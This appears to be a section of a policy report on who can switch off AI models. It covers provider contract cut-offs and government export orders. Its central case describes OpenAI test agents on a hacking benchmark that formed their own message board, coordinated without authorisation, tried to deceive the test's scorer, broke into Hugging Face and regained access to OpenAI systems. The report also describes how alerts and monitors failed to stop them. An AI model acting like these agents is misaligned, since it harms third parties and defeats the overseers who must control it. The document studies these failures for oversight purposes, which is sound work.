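A provider can also end access by ending a contract, as OpenAI proposed to do with Cursor. Cursor is a program for writing software with AI agents, and lets users choose among several companies' models. Many developers therefore had access to OpenAI's models through a single contract. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026).

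Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. Euronext reports that OpenAI gave the social network X as an example. OpenAI also stood to gain commercially, since Codex competes with Cursor.

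The proposed date gave Cursor 76 days, the longest notice in the contract, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning. Cursor could use the time to test other models and warn its users, or choose an earlier date, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* notes. Possible replacements were already available in Cursor. Every plan included SpaceX's own Grok 4.5, and Anthropic said within hours that it planned more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

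IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that, under the plan, individual developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. OpenAI would then see each developer as a separate customer and could cut off one without affecting the rest. Cursor itself would lose its contractual access to future models such as Astra. These accounts describe a proposal, and Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said the company was in talks with OpenAI to resolve the dispute.

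Notice gives customers time to prepare, but it also gives time to anyone a provider wants to stop. A withdrawal with eleven weeks' notice would be useless against a fraud network. In a dispute between companies, the notice does little harm, and a customer who has built a business on the models has good reason to ask for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider cuts them off.

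### Dependence on another country's models

Companies outside the United States had no say in choosing the government that switched off Fable 5, and often had no contract that would compensate them. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that existing business continuity plans missed this risk because they were designed for failures by the provider. In June, Anthropic's systems worked, but the law barred the company from supplying the model, a problem it could not fix.

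India's large technology firms are exposed because many of the AI systems they build for clients worldwide depend on a few American companies. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told NDTV that one foreign government's decision had cut off Indian teams' access overnight. His company and the others quoted there sell technology services, so they have reason to stress the danger. Hua's developers, by comparison, lost no measurable output. The order did more to show how much damage a wider ban could do than to cause such damage.

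Ayub (2026), in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call*, observes that Gulf states have invested heavily in data centres, but that a country can host a technology without controlling it. Using a second American provider protects a customer against an order about one company, but not against an order that covers all American providers. A hosted Chinese model exposes the customer to the Chinese government, which has its own export controls. Only a copy of the weights on the customer's own hardware avoids all these risks, but the customer then has to run the model.

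Competitors quickly used the worry about export controls to market their own models. According to Lawfare, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Advertising doesn't show how many customers moved, but each customer that switches away from an American provider reduces the number of agents that the next American order can reach. Each order therefore weakens the government's control a little, especially if customers think the reason for it was poor.

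### Who may switch a model off

A few companies hold the power to withdraw a model, and in June 2026 one government department used that power on short notice. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates control over AI and can become a way to punish companies that displease the government. The think tank would prefer that governments work on repairing vulnerable software.

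The circumstances of the order give this objection some force. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Sacks described the order as a last resort, and none of this proves that it was a punishment, but there was little to stop the government from using it as one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

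CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order also hurt the people who defend computer systems, because they lost the models too. Mythos 5's partners had been using it for this work, and the first to get it back waited two weeks.

The main reply is that developers can offer dangerous capabilities only because they can withdraw them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It sold a restricted version to the public on the assumption that some jailbreaks would succeed, and relied on monitoring and retained data to find and stop the resulting attacks. When Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, Anthropic could train a new classifier and apply it to every user on July 1. It could not have done this if it had published the weights. Shevlane argues for structured access on these grounds, but in this case a government could also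 cut off access.

The reply holds only while others cannot get the same capability elsewhere. The Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If that is right, revocable access gives defenders less than a year to prepare, which is still useful when a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them. The June order gave them less time than that if Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model the order did not cover, could have produced the same findings.

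Even where revocation is worthwhile, the reply justifies giving a provider the ability to revoke access but not letting one department order it in secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and procedure.

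Emergencies complicate this, because a full review could take longer than an attack. A law could let the government act at once and then require it to present its evidence to an independent reviewer within days. It could also require officials to try narrower measures first. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of such measures. Two of them, a classifier aimed at one technique and a list of approved organisations, appeared in this case only after the models had been off for two weeks.

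## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI owned the model, the servers and the programs that ran the agents, so it could have stopped a single run, the whole test or the model itself without involving a customer, a court or another company. The agents had no outside operator who could have moved them to a different model. In the first section's formula, s was 1 and f was 0, so the share of agents still running was 1 − d. But OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week after it ended, so d was 0 throughout the attack.

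### A test with tasks that no model had solved

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the safeguards it applies to customers' requests. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

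In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Some were probably impossible, because the specified flaw offered no way to reach the flag. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and many ran for days. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

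*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account of what the agents did. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and worked at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied free computing and could redact unpublished information.

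About 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, because three people could not have read them in six days. They warn that the model's summaries may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

### An organisation that nobody designed

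Tens of thousands of agents ran in separate environments, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task used this service to post a request for help that other agents could read. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

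About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes this handover as the arrival of a "new boss". While the successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

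Rules developed in a similar way. Agents posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and they named an "owner" for shared files. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but no other agent used it. Another agent apparently came up with the same idea a few hours later, and this time other agents adopted it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began publishing keys for signing messages, so others could check who had sent an instruction.

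This network does not fit neatly into any of the three layouts in the first section. It had coordinators, but no programmer had appointed them, and other agents took over when they left. Like Moltbook, it had a shared forum, but nearly all its members ran the same model and many had the same problem, which probably made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood terse messages, perhaps because they were copies of one model working on similar tasks.

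OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit carried over to situations without the tool. In rare cases during training, agents found other ways to share information and received rewards for the results, which reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as training went on.

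The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cooperation. Within hours of the board's creation, agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they assumed the test's scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an early account of the incident, says the agents read the test's answer key. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

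About 700 agents joined the attack. They included more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some declined to join. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead without any person's permission after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In another case, an agent invited vetoes, waited about 40 seconds and took the silence as consent. The agents had made these supervision-like rules themselves and could ignore them.

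### What interrupted the network and what did not

Before the attack, OpenAI erased a message board that agents had built during training runs in May and June. This was a side effect of rebuilding the package service on July 5 and 6. Agents set up a new board less than three days after the rebuild. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board was in use, so erasing the messages did not remove the model's tendency to write them.

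Stopping agents had a larger effect. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the agents had also found little there that helped them deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs, but they could not identify it. If they are right, much of the network lost its model by accident, eight days before OpenAI connected the agents with the attack.

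Hugging Face ended the rest of the attack on July 13 by revoking the stolen credentials and locking the agents out of its systems. It did not need OpenAI's help, nor did it need to know whose agents they were. Like the mail account in Perez's example, the credentials were a point of control that did not depend on the model provider.

But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents kept running on OpenAI's servers. Over the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access that OpenAI had not granted. Shutting down the first model alone would not have prevented this, because other agents could still have read the files its agents left behind.

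### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's two reports, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company detected or handled the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not end the activity |
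| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 4 to 5 | Agents overloaded the package service, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The agents' environment was running again | Resumed its hacking tests |
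| July 11 to 13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping ExploitGym runs within six hours |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were tracing the same stolen credentials | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

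OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June 27 alert is the most telling, because responders identified the test and the message board 14 days before the attack. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident, and who were deciding whether to restart the tests, did not know about the board or recognise the significance of the agents' communication.

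The decision not to stop the run in June may have seemed reasonable at the time. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so responders may have thought an alert was explained once they traced it to the test. Security staff had to tell whether an agent was attacking its assigned target or the systems around it, and a mistake either way would have caused serious problems. Stopping every run that triggered an alert would have made such tests nearly impossible to complete.

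OpenAI took even longer to discover another incident. On June 18, one of its agents opened non-public Medicare files in Australia, and the company did not learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began, but that attack involved hundreds of agents, which left far more traces, and Hugging Face was conducting its own investigation. A single agent that opens some files and moves on may go unnoticed.

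Being able to shut off a model and knowing when to do it are therefore separate conditions for control. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic knew when to act because the government ordered it to, and it did so within hours. OpenAI began stopping runs almost as quickly once its staff took an alert seriously, but that was 22 days after the alert in June, even though OpenAI owned the model, the servers and the agents.

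### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Stopping everything connected with the research model took longer than stopping the test. By July 23, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still running with little traffic. Even the model's owner needed ten days from the July 19 alert to find every copy. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool for halting tests across the company by the type of agent or task, so it apparently had no such tool in July.

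OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs, and some other research was slowly resuming. The company said that this work had come at significant cost and had delayed its research. Banning an account mostly hurts the customer, but stopping an internal model delays the provider's own products, which gives the provider a reason to hesitate when outsiders can see the least of what it is doing.

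The August changes restrict the internet access of agents inside the company. High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another service. They may use only a cached service, and only when a specific task requires it. OpenAI considers requests from other research projects case by case. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning during tests and during all training with tools. For its more capable Astra-class models, the monitoring covers every use with tools.

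OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but not strong evidence, because the company improved the monitors after studying this incident and then judged them against it. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on June 27 did not. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

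The rule removes some of the discretion that failed in June, but a network of agents can do a lot in 30 minutes. On July 11, agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials with each other 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to notify staff after its monitors detect a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone stops a run. A shutdown after an hour would still have prevented most of the damage, since the agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to gaining administrator-level control across several. For faster attacks, OpenAI says it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

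The case also shows a gap between the controls on customers and those inside a laboratory. In a test that OpenAI created after the incident, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and program that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI alone. If it holds, agents sold to the public are considerably safer than those that attacked Hugging Face. But a company will always have to run some models before it knows which safeguards they need.

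### When screening blocks the defenders

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-based system for sorting security alerts. SC Media reported that the agents had taken more than 17,000 actions. To reconstruct what had happened, Hugging Face's security team first sent the logs to hosted models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

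The team turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. No provider could refuse the requests, and the team could analyze the attackers' data and the stolen credentials without sending them outside the company. Even if a provider had allowed the requests, the credentials were a good reason to use a local model, since sending them to a provider would have added one more place they could leak from.

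The refusals follow from the way providers screen requests. A classifier can detect an attack command but often cannot distinguish a sender who wants to run it from one who wants to find out what it did. A stricter filter therefore blocks more investigators as well as more attackers. The filter also affects only people who use that provider with its safeguards switched on. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while Hugging Face's own work was blocked. At the time, the company could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. It was using neither, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for its own test.

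A provider can reduce this problem by checking who is asking. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, until OpenAI gave them access without its cyber classifiers, which they call crucial for their work. But OpenAI had invited them to work in its offices. A company responding to a break-in would have to prove its identity and purpose to a provider that may never have heard of it, and an attacker could make the same request with forged evidence. The provider would do better to approve defenders before an emergency, as Anthropic did when it chose partners for Mythos 5, though this leaves out victims who did not expect to need access.

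Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that defenders who plan to rely on a hosted model should test it on real malicious material beforehand. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run GLM-5.2, but many smaller victims would have neither.

The episode complicates proposals to keep capable models behind providers' interfaces. Providers cannot control GLM-5.2, whether an investigator or a criminal runs it, but a rule that kept such models off the public internet would have taken away Hugging Face's fallback. Giving approved defenders better access to hosted models would weaken this objection, but it would not help an organisation that cannot send its logs to another company. Such an organisation can protect itself better if it has a model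 that nobody else can switch off.

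## What a home computer can run, and how far it trails hosted models

Hugging Face could fall back on GLM-5.2 because it had servers large enough to run the model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which is too many for an ordinary home computer to hold. A home computer can run smaller open-weight models, and an agent that uses one needs no provider. The effect of cutting off an agent's access to hosted models therefore depends partly on what those smaller models can do.

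### Memory for the weights

A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory while the model runs, preferably in the fast memory of a graphics card. If a model has P parameters and the computer stores each one in b bits, the weights take up

P × b / 8

bytes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. People who run models at home usually compress them by rounding each parameter to a coarser scale, a technique called quantisation. At 4 bits the weights need a quarter of the space. The table compares three sizes of model with a graphics card that has 24 GB of memory.

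| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | On a 24 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | Fits, with 19.5 GB left |
| 26 billion | 52 GB | 13 GB | Fits, with 11 GB left |
| 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | Needs 16 cards for the weights alone |

Compressed files are slightly larger in practice. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5, which brings the 26-billion-parameter model to 14 GB.

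Compression also reduces quality somewhat. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face's website, puts the usual loss from 4-bit compression at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from about ten tests. The article gives the best model for a top MacBook Pro in May 2026 a score of 47. That model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and would need 142 GB at 4 bits, more than the laptop's 128 GB. A volunteer reduced it to 80.8 GB by storing most of the weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8.

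### How fast the model can answer

To produce each token, the computer has to read weights from memory. Its speed therefore has a ceiling of roughly

memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the computer can read per second. A MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB per second. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads about 40 GB for every token, so the ceiling is just under 14 tokens per second. The laptop article reports 8 to 12.

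Many newer models are divided into parts called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the computer doesn't have to read all the weights. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, or about 2.6 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The formula gives a ceiling above 200 tokens per second on the same laptop, but the article reports 40 to 60. The ceiling is a poor prediction for these models, presumably because the weights are read so quickly that other work takes up most of the time.

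This design saves time but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, which is 20 GB at 4 bits each. The newest MacBook Pro reads 614 GB per second from memory, so it could in principle produce 30 tokens per second if the model fitted there. If the weights stayed on a drive that reads 5 GB per second, each token would take up to four seconds, and a 1,000-token answer could take more than an hour. Keeping the most-used experts in memory would help, but probably not enough for an agent that has to answer hundreds of times.

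A model that fits in memory is fast enough for a few agents. Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so the newest laptop can generate at most 41 tokens per second with it. At half that speed, the laptop would need about 49 seconds to write the 1,000 tokens that the agent in the earlier cost example produces every ten minutes. It could serve about a dozen such agents in turn, or fewer once the time to process their prompts is included. A fleet of 1,000 agents would need more than 80 laptops.

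### The memory that a long history needs

Besides the weights, memory must hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and answer so that the model does not have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimates it at about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and 16 GB for 20,000, and allows another 2 GB for the software.

With those estimates, a 24 GB card can hold the following.

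| Model at 4 bits | Total with 8,000 tokens | Total with 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 14 GB | 23 GB |
| 26 billion parameters | 23 GB | 32 GB, too large |

The example agent sends 20,000 tokens with each call, so its owner would have to use the smaller model, buy a larger card or shorten the history. These figures are cautious, because Epoch AI assumed one cache size for all models, though small ones often need less, and the cache can also be compressed. But the problem gets worse as an agent works, because a program such as Codex adds to the history at every step. On the laptops, output slows by 30 to 50 percent once the text passes about 10,000 tokens.

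### The best open-weight models trail by months

People often confuse two lags when they argue about open models. The first is how long the best open-weight models of any size take to match the best hosted models. The second is how long models that fit on consumer hardware take to do the same.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It scores models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. This standard is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled results. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points,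 about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. The leading companies also sometimes withhold their most capable models, as OpenAI did with the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed.

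The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short tasks, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the same model about eight months behind across a broader set of abilities. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The gap may have widened again since AISI's tests, or Epoch AI and AISI may only be testing different things. A range of four to eight months covers all these results.

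### The best model for one graphics card trails by more

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost less than $2,500. In late November 2026, Epoch's list of work on open-weight models included no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

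Epoch AI estimated the largest model that would fit entirely in a graphics card's memory at 4 bits with a history of 8,000 tokens. Its limit was 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the best scores of models within those limits and another through the best scores of all models, and measured the average time between the two.

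| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the next two tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three tests overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, which would make the lag in everyday use somewhat longer than the tests show. Both lags are measured from the frontier, the best model of any kind at a given time, so adding them would count the same delay twice.

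Small models have improved a lot since August 2025. In May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the version of the Intelligence Index used in the laptop article, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has ten times as many parameters. Two years earlier, the best model that could run on a top MacBook Pro had scored 10. The laptop's maximum memory was the same then, so the increase came from better models. These scores come from uncompressed hosted copies, and a compressed copy on a laptop would do slightly worse.

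Frontier models also improved in that time, so these scores do not show whether the lag shrank. One forecast suggests a longer lag than Epoch AI's. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 is about as good as GPT-5.2, a home computer would reach that level around two years after GPT-5.2 came out. Osman founded a company that works on local AI, so he has little reason to be pessimistic about it. However, he may have had more demanding work in mind than the questions in Epoch AI's tests.

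### Small models and long agent tasks

An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so a small difference in reliability can have a large effect. If a model does each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Over 10 steps, a model with 99 percent accuracy per step succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, and one with 98 percent accuracy succeeds in 82 percent. Over 100 steps, their success rates are 37 and 13 percent. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer.

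In tests, large open-weight models fall behind leading closed ones as the input gets longer. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave models tasks in environments with descriptions of different lengths. At 8,000 tokens, open models such as GLM-4.7 did about as well as leading closed ones. A gap opened at around 32,000 tokens, and with longer descriptions the closed models were right two to three times as often.

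Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 shows the same problem in hacking. For the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They estimate the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

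The evidence is thinner and less consistent for models that fit on a home computer. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5 on 30 tasks. The best of them matched GPT-5 overall, and many could handle short, routine tool use. GPT-5 did better on long planning tasks, but neither it nor the open-weight models were reliable on them. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so a model that matches it may still be well behind the best current models.

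*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on the same kind of task at different lengths. Llama-3.1-8B always succeeded with two steps, but only 73 percent of the time with four and 13 percent with sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B, which is nine times larger, also succeeded in only about one in eight trials at sixteen steps, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in one in three. These are all older models, and their results are stronger evidence that long tasks are hard than that small models are worse at them.

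Newer small models do better, at least against others of their size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its models with 7 and 3.7 billion parameters lead similar open models by wide margins at repairing software and on a test of tool use in banking. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the performance of Qwen3.6 27B depended heavily on the program around it. The model completed 54.5 percent of 729 office tasks when it could type commands into a terminal, but only 31.9 percent when it had to use a fixed set of tools. It still did worse than the leading hosted models.

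None of these studies converts the difference into a lag in months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best-known measure of long tasks, covers leading models and leaves out some releases because METR lacks the capacity to test them all. The lag for home models on long agent tasks is therefore unknown, but it is probably longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found using mostly short questions.

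### Most leading open-weight models need a server

The open-weight models closest to the frontier are much too large for a home computer. The table's sizes for the larger models come from two software vendors, Composio (in *GLM 5.2 vs Kimi K3*) and Kimchi (in a post).

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Weights at 4 bits | 24 GB cards for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Not disclosed at launch | 1,400 GB | 59 |
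| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |

Many people use hosted copies of open-weight models, partly because of the models' size. Even research groups do this. Epoch AI's data list the hosting companies Fireworks and Together beside several of the open-weight models it scored, and AISI used hosts other than the developers for its tests.

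A hosting company also has lower costs per token than a home user, because it can read the weights once to produce a token for each of many customers, while a person running one agent has to read them all for every token. The example agent would cost about nine cents a day on DeepSeek's hosted V4.1 Flash, so the $2,500 price of a graphics card would cover 76 years of use. But the owner of a gaming computer already has the card, and may care more about privacy or avoiding refusals than about cost.

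If a hosting company closes an agent owner's account, the agent stops only until the owner finds the same model at another host, unless the hosts share information about the people they ban. The owner can also rent a bare server and install the model there. The server company can end the rental, but it does not process the agent's requests, so it has no prompts to screen or token counts to examine. Someone running a fleet of harmful agents may look to it like any other customer who uses a lot of computing power.

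There is no reliable count of agents that run on local models. Researchers can scan the internet for programs such as Ollama, which CopyCop's operator used, but a scan finds only servers that accept connections from strangers. It misses models that answer only programs on their own machine or sit behind a home router. Finding an open server also doesn't prove that an agent is using it, because the owner may have installed it to try it once. Download counts are no more reliable, since one person can download a model many times and another can copy a single download to a thousand machines.

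### When a fixed level of ability matters more than the gap

Hosted models keep improving too, so home computers may never catch up. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", and adds that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities the models have. If the lag stayed constant, hosted models would always be ahead, but every ability they have now would reach open-weight models after a delay, and home computers after a longer one.

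Whether hosted models' continuing lead over local ones protects anyone depends on what the agent has to overcome. CopyCop's local models could already rewrite news well enough for the network's purposes in 2025, and better hosted models do not make those articles less useful to it. Similarly, people do not become harder to deceive with fraudulent messages when companies release better models, though a good spam filter may stop a message before anyone reads it.

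Computer networks that nobody maintains also don't get harder to attack. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, without human help after the initial access. If one in ten is its true success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this figure applies only to victims who are not monitoring their networks. The best hosted models completed the same attack in six or seven of ten attempts, but their lead doesn't make these victims any safer from Kimi K3.

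The lag matters more where defenders use the better models to make attacks harder. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders, but that time helps only if their fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, could reduce that danger by delivering updates faster, whichever model the attackers use.

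This difference between tasks also affects f in the first section's formula, the share of agents that continue on another model after a cut-off. Suppose a provider identifies and cuts off 480 agents, and 70 percent of them do work that a home computer can handle. If the operators of those agents all switch to local models, 336 agents continue and 144 stop. As home models improve, they can handle more kinds of work, even if hosted models stay just as far ahead. The provider keeps its power longest over agents that need the best available model, such as those that search for unknown flaws in well-defended software.

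## Experiments with agents that carry their own model

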